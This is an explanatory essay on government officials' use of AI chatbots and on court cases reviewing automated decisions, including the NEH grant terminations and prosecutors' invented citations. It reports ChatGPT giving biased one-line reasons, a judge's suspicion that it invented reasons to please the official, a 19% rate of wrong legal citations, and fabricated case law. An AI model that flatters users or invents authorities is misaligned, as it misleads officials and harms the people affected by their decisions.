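Information requests have so far been a weak check on ministers' use of AI. In April, DSIT (2025) withheld information in response to a request for four other ministers' official prompts to ChatGPT and similar tools. In another response, DSIT said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. Both answers could be true, since the April request also covered other AI systems. *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* shows that a much broader request, for all ministers' chatbot records, was refused on cost grounds. The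 Scottish Government told a requester that it had no ministerial chat logs because its ministers don't use such tools.

In Washington State, journalists at Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT logs, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Officials had used the chatbot for speeches, policy documents, grant applications and replies to residents. About half the sentences in one mayor's letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. Without the logs, the letter would have looked like any other. Other states may handle such logs differently. In California, whether agencies must keep staff prompts is an open question, according to CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026).

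### What officials ask chatbots

The largest collection of such logs comes from *GovChat*, which describes itself as the first empirical study of generative chatbot use in government. Using press releases and public records requests, the researchers catalogued chatbot deployments by 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments, and obtained 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026. The threads come from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota.

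Officials' prompts differed from those in existing collections of public chats. Besides ordinary office work such as drafting emails, officials used chatbots for these tasks:

| Use | Threads | Share of 3,216 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis | 651 | 20.2% |
| Contracting | 508 | 15.8% |
| Public outreach | 319 | 9.9% |

The abstract gives the last share as 9%, but 319 threads come to 9.9%. Some of the difference from the public may come from how researchers collect public chats. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two widely used collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, whose conversations come from people who happened to use particular free services. Neither these public users nor the 15 jurisdictions that released their logs are a representative sample.

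Officials use general-purpose chatbots for work with public consequences. *GovChat* found that 19% of the legal citations in the chatbots' answers were wrong. It also found misstatements of law, and officials who delegated value judgements to the chatbot. The 19% covers citations as the chatbots generated them, and officials may have caught many of the errors before using them. Checking this requires the finished documents as well as the logs, and the journalists in Washington obtained both for the mayor's letter.

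The public knows which of the 53 federal agencies have chatbots, but none of the threads come from those agencies, so the public has no comparable evidence of what their staff ask the chatbots.

### Disclosure, privacy and candid advice

Without records laws, outsiders would know almost nothing about how officials use AI assistants. Registers mostly omit these tools or describe them in a single line, and agencies have little reason to publicise the kind of mistakes found in the logs.

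Privacy is a good reason to withhold parts of a log. An official who pastes in a claimant's file puts that person's illness or debts into the log, so the people most exposed are often members of the public. Agencies can remove such details before release, but this takes staff time, and more of it if requests multiply. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* describes organised campaigns that submitted information requests in bulk.

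Officials may be less candid with AI if their questions could become public. An official should be able to ask what is wrong with her minister's plan, or test a bad idea before dropping it. If she expects to read her question in a newspaper, she may not ask it, or she may ask it on her own phone. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* warns that restrictive policies already push a lot of AI use to places where agencies can't see it, and fear of publicity could well do the same.

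That argument applies much better to exploratory questions than to text that officials go on to use. When a chatbot drafts a refusal letter or supplies the reasons in it, the prompt is part of how the state reached its decision. The person refused has a strong claim to see it, whatever the rules for journalists. Agencies should keep prompts and outputs from individual cases at least until the deadline for a challenge has passed, and give them to the person concerned on request. They could delay or refuse the release of policy brainstorming, as they often can with other internal advice.

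Separating official prompts from personal ones costs money, which is why Kyle's department refused the first request. A separate account for official work would have avoided much of that cost, because it would have contained no personal prompts to remove.

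## How courts review automated decisions

Someone who obtains the prompt behind her refusal letter can use it as evidence in a judicial review. The rules differ between countries, but a claimant generally has to get through five steps. The table applies these steps to the village sports club, on the assumption that the grants office is in England.

| Step | What the court asks | What the club could answer |
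|---|---|---|
| A challengeable act | Did a public body use public power, or fail to use it when it should have? | The office refused the grant |
| Standing | Does the claimant have a sufficient interest in the matter? | The club applied and lost |
| Disclosure | How did the body reach its decision? | The office must explain this to the court, including any part the AI played |
| A ground | What was unlawful about it? | The official adopted the AI's list of failed criteria without judging the application herself |
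| A remedy | What should the court order? | Cancel the refusal and make the office decide again |

The club must file its claim promptly, and within three months unless the court extends the time. It also needs the court's permission to proceed, so it must have a plausible argument before it sees most of the office's evidence.

The law firm Jenner & Block divides the main grounds for review into illegality, irrationality and procedural unfairness. It suggests that a decision based on a fact the AI invented could be irrational. An office that relies too heavily on an algorithm could be "fettering its discretion", or treating a question as settled in advance when the law requires judgement in each case. The firm expects irrationality and unfairness to matter most for AI, but in the leading cases so far, claimants have had more success challenging a system's legal basis or the secrecy around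 it. None of those systems was a language model, though courts have begun to rule on officials' use of generative AI, as in a US case about humanities grants.

### Bridges: legal basis and the duty to check for bias

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles at public events, and software compared each passing face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If two faces were similar enough, the software alerted an officer, who looked at both images and decided whether to act. The police used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

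Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras twice, once on a Cardiff shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He wasn't on a watchlist, so the software would have deleted his image almost immediately. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

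One of these was the legal basis for using the cameras. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", and the law must be clear enough to limit officials' discretion. The police could point to data protection legislation, a national code on surveillance cameras and their own policies, but none of these clearly settled where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. On the shopping street, one list contained 536 people, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. By similar reasoning, a policy that lets officials run medical files through an AI assistant "where appropriate" might be too vague.

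Bridges also won on equality grounds. British public bodies have a duty to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, among other characteristics. The police had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Its manufacturer, NEC, refused to disclose details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive, but one of its managers assured the court that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias from such a general description.

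The judges didn't decide which of them was right. They held that the police had to satisfy themselves about bias, either directly or through independent verification, and couldn't delegate this duty to a vendor. NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but it didn't excuse the police. Nor did the fact that they were still trialling the system, since a trial is a particularly good time to look for bias.

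The police had two other defences, and both are likely to come up again with generative AI. They argued that an officer checked every match. The court answered that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and that checking each match doesn't show whether the software is biased.

The police also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, which he thought showed no bias. The alerts were false for 124 men and 84 women. These numbers can't show whether the software treated the sexes equally, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past without causing an alert. Two invented crowds show why this matters:

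| Crowd | False alerts per 100,000 men | False alerts per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 men and 100,000 women | 124 | 84 |
| 150,000 men and 50,000 women | 83 | 168 |

The same 208 false alerts would give women a lower false alert rate than men in one crowd and twice the men's rate in the other. The police couldn't recover the real numbers because they deleted unmatched faces to protect privacy. They could still have tested the software separately on a set of faces whose sex and ethnicity they knew. Similarly, a department that uses a closed language model to summarise benefit claims could submit pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's name and compare the summaries, without needing anything from the vendor.

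The third successful ground was that the data protection impact assessment was deficient, because the police wrote it assuming that they weren't infringing anyone's right to private life.

The court granted a declaration, a formal statement that the police had acted unlawfully. It didn't ban facial recognition, and it found no clear evidence that this software was biased. The police could use it again once they had written clearer rules and done the checks.

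### SyRI: a secret risk model

Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits of an interference with private life justify it. The Court of Appeal weighed the potentially great benefits of the cameras against their minor effect on Bridges himself. Six months earlier, a Dutch court had reached the opposite result about a fraud detection system.

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), let Dutch public bodies combine their files on people's work, taxes, housing, benefits and much else. A risk model awarded points for suspicious signs, such as two people who claim benefits at different addresses but seem to live together. If someone's points passed a threshold, analysts reviewed the case and could issue a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating. The authorities didn't notify people about these reports, so only people who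 already knew about the register of reports could ask whether they were in it.

Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the Dutch state. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that the state had a compelling reason to fight fraud, and that risk profiles aren't unlawful in themselves. But the state hadn't disclosed the indicators, how the model combined them or the evidence that they worked. The state said inspectors had validated the model, but the court could not check this.

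This secrecy mattered for three reasons. People couldn't defend themselves against a report without knowing how the system produced it. The model might also link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, a real concern because the state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. And although analysts checked the model's results for mistakes, their final selection was also secret. The Hague District Court further objected that almost any personal data could go into SyRI and that no independent body reviewed a project before it began. It therefore declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

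Both courts applied the same article of the Convention. The English judges had a fairly full description of how the cameras worked and one man's brief encounter with them. The Dutch judges were reviewing legislation. They couldn't see how SyRI worked and counted that against the state. The claimants didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, which would have been nearly impossible.

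Governments can fairly object that fraudsters would exploit a published list of indicators. The Dutch ruling leaves some room for secrecy, because the court would have considered legal safeguards that made up for the lack of transparency. For instance, an independent body could inspect the model in confidence before each project. A vendor's assurance that its language model is accurate would be a much weaker safeguard.

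### Robodebt: debts that the law didn't support

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic but did more damage than either of these systems. An unemployed person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. To look for overpayments, the government took her income for the whole year from tax records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The government's method averaged her earnings over the whole year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight. She appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, although she had reported everything. The government asked people in her position to correct the figures, often years later, and usually demanded repayment if they couldn't find their old payslips.

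The law allowed the government to recover a debt only if the person owed one, and an average of their income couldn't establish that. The government conceded this in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the information behind Deanna Amato's alleged debt couldn't support the conclusion that she owed it. No judge decided the question after full argument, even though it affected hundreds of thousands of people.

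In June 2021, Justice Murphy approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in addition to refunds. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after a royal commission had uncovered more about what officials knew.

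Robodebt shows that a court can find an automated decision unlawful without understanding how the software works. The court only has to determine what the law requires the official to establish and whether the material the official had could establish it. If an AI assistant infers from bank statements that a claimant "probably" had undeclared work, the official still needs evidence of the work.

### Houston: scores that nobody could check

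From 2011 to 2015, Houston's public schools rated many of their teachers with a secret formula. The company SAS compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then adjusted the result for statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category. The school district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly by whether they met this goal.

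Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the district's use of the scores gave teachers due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before a state takes away someone's property. Most of the teachers' contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them.

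The scores failed this test on the evidence before the court. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and wouldn't show it even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Wrong data or faulty code could cause mistakes, but the district wouldn't promptly correct even known mistakes. Recalculating one teacher's score meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

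The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He rejected their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be used at all. The Constitution lets a government use a fairly crude measure, as long as people can challenge mistakes in how it applies the measure to them. He also respected the company's secrets, reasoning that the district could not both keep those secrets and dismiss teachers based on the scores.

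The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. Education Week (2017) reports that the district could not see how the scores were calculated either. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores, because no contractor would meet the court's standard. The union had an interest in calling the result a victory, but the district had already dropped SAS in 2016.

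A language model is easier to challenge than the Houston formula in one way, because a veteran who has both his file and the AI summary can find an omission without seeing the model's code. Reproducing the summary is harder, since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt and the vendor may have replaced the model. To satisfy the Houston standard, a department should save the source documents, the model's version, and each prompt and output.

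### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

All these claimants challenged something the state had done. Joseph Pintarich instead tried to hold the Australian tax office to something it had written, and lost because the court found that the office had written it without making a decision.

In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,788, including about A$335,000 in interest. He asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer discussed the request with him, typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had the letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* adds that the template didn't let the officer change the text.

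Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error and pursued him for most of the interest. The difference between the original debt and the lump sum was almost A$318,000.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against the taxpayer by two judges to one. All three judges agreed that the tax office's letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer hadn't reached a conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. The tax office had therefore made no decision about the interest and could still refuse to cancel it.

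Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the officer had the authority to decide, was doing his ordinary job and sent what anyone would take for a decision. He thought that letting officials disown such a letter by giving evidence of what they had really been thinking would undermine administrative law. He also warned that machines were already making decisions without human thought, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He doubted the majority's view that cases like this would be rare. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear an appeal.

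Kerr had the better argument about responsibility. The tax office chose the template, and an officer chose to send the letter unread, whereas Pintarich could not have known what the officer was thinking. The majority's rule has a sensible purpose, since it stops a typing error from costing the public money. But the law could instead let an agency correct its decisions under set conditions, which would at least make it consider the person who had relied on them.

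### What Pintarich would mean for AI

A similar case could easily arise with a staff assistant. Suppose the grants official asks it for a letter telling the sports club that its application is under consideration. The assistant writes that the office has approved the grant, the official sends the letter without reading it, and the club orders new floodlights. If a court followed *Pintarich*, the club would not have a grant, despite the letter. Generative AI probably makes this mistake more likely than a template does, because it composes new sentences each time.

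A public chatbot's answer is even less like a decision, because no official has considered the person's case. Someone who gets a wrong answer can still apply and receive a decision that a court could review, but only if she doubts the chatbot enough to try.

The rule produces an absurd result when a system refuses claims automatically. Read literally, it means the refusals are not decisions, so an agency could escape review by removing the last human from the process. Legislatures can prevent this, and some Australian statutes already treat a computer's decision as the agency's own. The majority also accepted that its description of a decision might not fit every legal question, so a court that wanted to review an automated refusal could probably distinguish the case.

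*Pintarich* might even help a claimant. If an official approved an AI's refusal without thinking about it, she could argue that nobody has decided her claim yet and that the office still has to do so. The same argument could also help if she had missed the deadline for challenging a refusal.

### Yorston: reviewing what a computer produces

In New Zealand, Allan Yorston went to court to challenge his official criminal history, a report that the Ministry of Justice produces from the courts' case management system. A software fault in the system had replaced the date of each conviction with the date of the sentence. The High Court held that it couldn't review such a report because producing it was "essentially mechanical" and involved no decision.

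In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand disagreed. It reasoned that the courts must be able to review the result because the ministry runs the system, is ultimately responsible for its accuracy and exercises the government's executive powers when it produces a report. The court left the extent of that review to another case.

The approach in *Yorston* is much better suited to automation than the majority's in *Pintarich*, because it depends on who is responsible for the system rather than on whether anyone thought about the decision. The two rulings don't strictly conflict. Pintarich wanted the court to treat a letter as binding, while Yorston wanted it to examine a report for mistakes, so a court could review an automated output without holding the state to everything in it.

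The court still dismissed Yorston's appeal because there was nothing left to order. The ministry had already corrected his history report by deleting the column of conviction dates, and an official had fixed an error in a related report. The judges were concerned that two reports from one system contained several errors, especially as courts rely on such reports every day in sentencing. But nobody had prepared evidence on the cause, and the government's lawyer couldn't help, so the judges did not examine it. In July, the Supreme Court of New Zealand, also in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), refused a further appeal. It saw no live issue and little prospect of overturning the finding that the errors were administrative and not deliberate.

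*Automation under review*, a note by the law firm Simpson Grierson, says the appeal ruling puts agencies on notice that courts can review AI-driven decisions. This inference is reasonable, but the case concerned ordinary software and the judges didn't mention AI. Their view also did not affect the result, so a later court might give it less weight.

### People who don't know, and cases that come too late

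Judicial review depends on someone who knows that a system was involved and has the means to sue. Many of the people whose faces the Welsh police scanned probably didn't know about it, and the Dutch authorities didn't notify the people they flagged. A campaigner backed by the civil liberties group Liberty challenged the cameras, and a coalition of organisations challenged SyRI. An entry about a tool in a public register may give a claimant useful evidence, but if she finds it a year after she was refused, the English time limit will usually have passed.

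Even successful cases took years.

| Case | System in use, or act in dispute | Main ruling | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 2011–12 school year | May 2017 | The district had stopped using the scores |
| SyRI | Legislation in force from January 2014 | February 2020 | The authorities had launched five projects since 2015 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2019 | The government had claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people |
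| Bridges | May 2017 | August 2020 | The police may have scanned 500,000 faces |
| Pintarich | December 2014 | May 2018 | He had borrowed and paid the lump sum |
| Yorston | November 2023 | February 2026 | The ministry had corrected his report |

Some of this delay is ordinary, but governments can also avoid a ruling by conceding to the one person who sues. Before Amato's case, Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt, and the government reduced it to zero, which left the court with little to decide. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney had already found that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the government didn't appeal, so the scheme continued for more than two years.

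Courts also usually review one case at a time. Suppose an AI tool omits important evidence from 3% of 20,000 benefit files, and officials wrongly refuse those 600 people. If six of them sue and win, the office has to reconsider six claims. Each judge may think the error was isolated, and none has to ask how often the tool fails. The other 594 people gain nothing unless the office looks for them.

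Legal challenges have had wider effects when they targeted how a government set up a system rather than how it treated one person. The SyRI ruling removed the legal basis for every SyRI project, and the equality ruling in *Bridges* applied to the police's whole use of the cameras. A benefits claimant in Britain could use *Bridges* to ask whether the benefits office ever tested its AI tool for racial bias, and the vendor's refusal to share information would be a weak defence. But the equality duty wouldn't help her if the tool made serious mistakes equally often for everyone, and *Bridges* doesn't require the office to measure that error rate.

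## Court rulings on officials' use of generative AI

In early April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to writers, scholars, museums and universities. For many of the grants, a political appointee had asked ChatGPT whether they had anything to do with diversity. Two groups of scholars and writers sued, and on 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them on three grounds in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She also had to decide whether a government can disown reasons that a language model wrote for it.

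### What went into ChatGPT and what came out

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and similar subjects. Expert panels, NEH staff and an advisory council normally review an application before the chair decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed.

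NEH staff responded by rating the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created to cut spending, took over the review. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

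Fox then gave ChatGPT the description of each grant marked "N/A", which NEH staff thought had nothing to do with DEI. There were 1,162 of these grants, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a factual explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

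| Grant | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | Yes, because the event affected Black civil rights |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes, because it celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts | Yes, because it shares cultural heritage |
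| History of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Yes, because the industry influenced city officials |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes, because they recognise the veterans' contributions |
| War literature for veterans and the West Texas community | No, because the project focuses on veterans |

McMahon treated the two veterans' projects as evidence that ethnicity made the difference. The project descriptions also differed in other ways, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than a test that changes only one word. But ChatGPT's stated reason for flagging the first project was that it honoured Chinese Americans, which leaves little doubt that McMahon was right.

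McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and invented reasons to please him. That is possible, but the wording of the prompt explains much of the output by itself. Almost any project about history or culture relates to inclusion in some way, and the words "at all" meant that even a slight connection counted.

Fox could have reviewed the 1,162 descriptions without ChatGPT. At two minutes each, one person could have read them all in about 39 hours, roughly a working week.

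### How the answers became terminations

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the NEH staff's ratings. The resulting list marked 1,057 grants as DEI. Neither man read any of the applications. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with an answer.

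By the plaintiffs' account, Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They presumed these grants were wasteful because the Biden administration had awarded them, and marked them for termination unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 Biden-era grants were kept, including those for editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. ChatGPT therefore seems to have mostly supplied reasons for ending grants that DOGE would probably have ended anyway.

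NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The next day, Fox sent most of the termination notices from an account outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version of the notice cited the president's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities but didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so grantees couldn't learn from it how the government had chosen their grants.

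The court nearly didn't learn about the AI use either. The government first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. McMahon ordered it to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more. She could quote the prompt and the answers because Fox had kept them in a spreadsheet. If he had typed his questions into a browser and saved only a list of grants to cancel, the plaintiffs would have had much less to show her.

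### Three grounds that don't depend on AI

| Ground | Why the terminations were unlawful | Same result if Fox had sorted the grants by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | Congress gave power over NEH grants to its chair, and DOGE made the decisions | Yes |
| Free speech (First Amendment) | The government withdrew money because of the views it thought projects expressed, or because the previous administration had awarded it | Yes |
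| Equal protection (Fifth Amendment) | The government used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected traits as reasons to end grants | Yes, but the plaintiffs might have struggled to prove it |

The simplest ground was that DOGE lacked legal authority. The president's orders gave it an advisory role, and could not have given it powers that Congress had assigned to someone else. McDonald later testified that he had made the final decision, but McMahon gave this no weight because McDonald's own emails contradicted it. In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax office was able to go back on a promise in a letter because the official whose signature it carried had not actually made a decision. Similar reasoning helped the recipients here, since a letter in the chair's name could not replace a decision by the chair.

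On free speech, the government argued that it needn't pay for every kind of expression. McMahon accepted that Congress can limit what a programme funds and that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had created NEH to support independent scholarship and specifically told it to fund work on minority and tribal cultures. DOGE had treated those subjects as reasons to withdraw funding.

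ChatGPT's output mattered most as evidence for the equal protection claim. Officials who discriminate rarely record it, so claimants usually have to infer discrimination from patterns. In hundreds of instances, ChatGPT's output gave the reason in writing, which was that the project concerned Black, Jewish or Asian American people, or women. Fox then defended these reasons under oath. When asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he answered that it was "focused on a singular race". US courts require an exceptionally strong justification when the government classifies by race, and McMahon found that the terminations failed even the most lenient test.

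The plaintiffs had also argued that ending grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious", which is roughly the American counterpart of irrationality in English law. This claim would have tested the use of ChatGPT most directly, because the court would have had to ask whether a reasonable agency could rely on one-line answers about one-paragraph descriptions. But the plaintiffs didn't seek judgment on it, and McMahon declined to take jurisdiction over it. She mocked the answers at length, at one point wondering whether a whaling museum counted as DEI because whales were marginalised, but she was clear that their incoherence wasn't what made the terminations unlawful. The case is therefore weak authority for saying that governments may not act on inaccurate AI output.

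### Why the government couldn't blame ChatGPT

The government's lawyers suggested that if grants had been classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it, and that Fox had only used it to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon compared this argument to the excuse of a comedian's character who said the devil had made her do it.

The judge relied on the officials' own actions. They chose the tool, wrote the prompt that made a connection to DEI the criterion, and adopted the answers as their reasons. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and wrote that once officials adopt AI classifications in their official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

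The claim that ChatGPT had only provided context also lacked factual support, because nothing showed that a person had weighed its answers against anything else, such as an application or an expert's review. Fox's testimony further weakened the claim, because he agreed with the answers that the government's lawyers were trying to disown.

This reasoning is hard to fault. If the defence had succeeded, an official who wanted a discriminatory list could have asked an AI to write it and then followed it without consequences.

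It is less clear whether the reasoning extends to the many officials who will use a vendor's ready-made tool, with instructions they have never seen and a criterion they didn't write. McMahon's statement about equal protection rests on adoption alone, which suggests that the output would still count as the government's. The English court in *Bridges* was similarly unwilling to let the police use a supplier as an excuse. But in the NEH case officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so McMahon didn't need to decide whether adoption alone is enough.

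### If the prompt had been neutral and the review real

If Fox had read every application and corrected ChatGPT's mistakes, he would presumably have spared the Dutch house and the concert tapes. The Colfax documentary would still have lost its grant, because it really is about violence against Black Americans. McMahon remarked that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct". Careful review can help officials apply an unlawful criterion more accurately, but the resulting decisions are still unlawful.

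The table applies her reasoning to some other changes.

| Change to the facts | Authority | Free speech and equal protection |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE reads every application but still looks for DEI | Still unlawful | Still unlawful |
| NEH's chair decides, but still looks for DEI | Problem probably solved | Still unlawful |
| DOGE asks only whether grantees broke the terms of their grants | Still unlawful | Probably lawful |
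| NEH's chair asks that question, and someone checks each answer against the file | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

McMahon's order allows NEH to act in future on "lawful and individualized grounds", and doesn't prohibit the agency from using AI to do so.

A neutral prompt can still produce biased answers. For example, an agency might ask a model to rate each project's public value from 1 to 10, and the model might give projects on Black history lower scores with bland explanations. Under the US Constitution, a rule that looks neutral generally violates equal protection only if officials intended to discriminate. Fox's lists were an easy case because they named the groups openly. McMahon noted that Fox had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race, but she didn't hold that officials must test a model for bias before using it. Public bodies in Britain have that duty after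 *Bridges*, whether or not anyone intends to discriminate.

In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, used ChatGPT much more carefully. He asked it whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy, and quoted the answers in a ruling in the child's favour. In decision T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that he hadn't delegated his job to ChatGPT, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting it. He had also disclosed what he asked, which Fox never did. The test has a weakness, since any official can claim afterwards that she had already decided. That claim would be more convincing if her notes from before the prompt showed her reasoning.

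### What the grantees got, and the appeal

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and send every affected grantee a notice of her ruling. She certified a class action, so the judgment also covered grantees who hadn't sued. The government objected that each grant was different. She replied that the relevant issue was the common process, which hadn't depended on the details of any grant.

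This partly answers the worry that courts correct automated decisions one person at a time. When officials ask a model the same question about a thousand people, those people all have the same complaint. Sharing a complaint would help benefits claimants less if they wanted money, because each would still have to prove what she was owed.

Even the humanities grantees didn't get an order for payment, because claims for money under a federal contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and McMahon avoided intruding on its jurisdiction. The ruling also came late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. Her grant period would have ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment.

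The plaintiffs' own appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit won't settle whether McMahon was right about ChatGPT, because it concerns claims she dismissed in 2025 about closed programmes and staff cuts at NEH. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that they appealed on 1 August 2025 and that the appeals court refused to speed up the case. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument.

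A challenge to the May ruling would go to the same appeals court, and it might not settle the ChatGPT question either. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued emergency orders suggesting that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon ruled that those orders did not cover her case because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, not on their grant agreements. If higher judges disagreed, they could overturn her ruling for lack of jurisdiction without addressing AI. If they left it alone, other judges could still choose whether to follow it, because it is the decision of a single trial judge.

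### Prosecutors who cited cases that don't exist

Andreea-Maria Tobosaru sold fireworks in Romania without a licence, and Romania asked Britain to send her back to serve four months in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, acted for the Romanian court. Britain can extradite a convicted person only if the sentence is at least four months. Tobosaru had received three months for each of two offences, merged into a four-month sentence. She argued that the court should look at each offence separately, but a leading case from 2008, *Pilecki*, was against her.

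On 3 June 2025 the CPS filed a document citing later cases that had supposedly followed *Pilecki*. Two of them, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, didn't exist. The CPS's junior barrister repeated both in a second document on 12 June. The invented cases were easy to miss because they supported a correct proposition, and nobody noticed them in the court's papers when another judge gave Tobosaru permission to appeal that September.

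Her lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the CPS in February 2026, a week before the hearing. The CPS apologised. In its fuller explanation, it said the citations had probably come from AI, but the critical failure was that its reviewing lawyer hadn't properly checked the document. It went through 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems.

In that explanation, the CPS wrongly told the court that its barristers had learned of the error from Tobosaru's side. The junior barrister had also failed to find the cases and had warned the CPS shortly before. The prosecution's main written argument for the hearing left out the false citations but didn't mention that anyone had noticed them. The CPS corrected its account in June, after the judge had circulated a draft judgment that repeated the mistake.

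In his judgment of 8 July in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, Sweeting (2026) dismissed the appeal, relying on real authorities. He accepted the apology and found that the false citations had made no difference because they came to light before the hearing. He expected lawyers to use AI more and thought this might be "both necessary and beneficial", but warned about using it without proper oversight, particularly for legal research.

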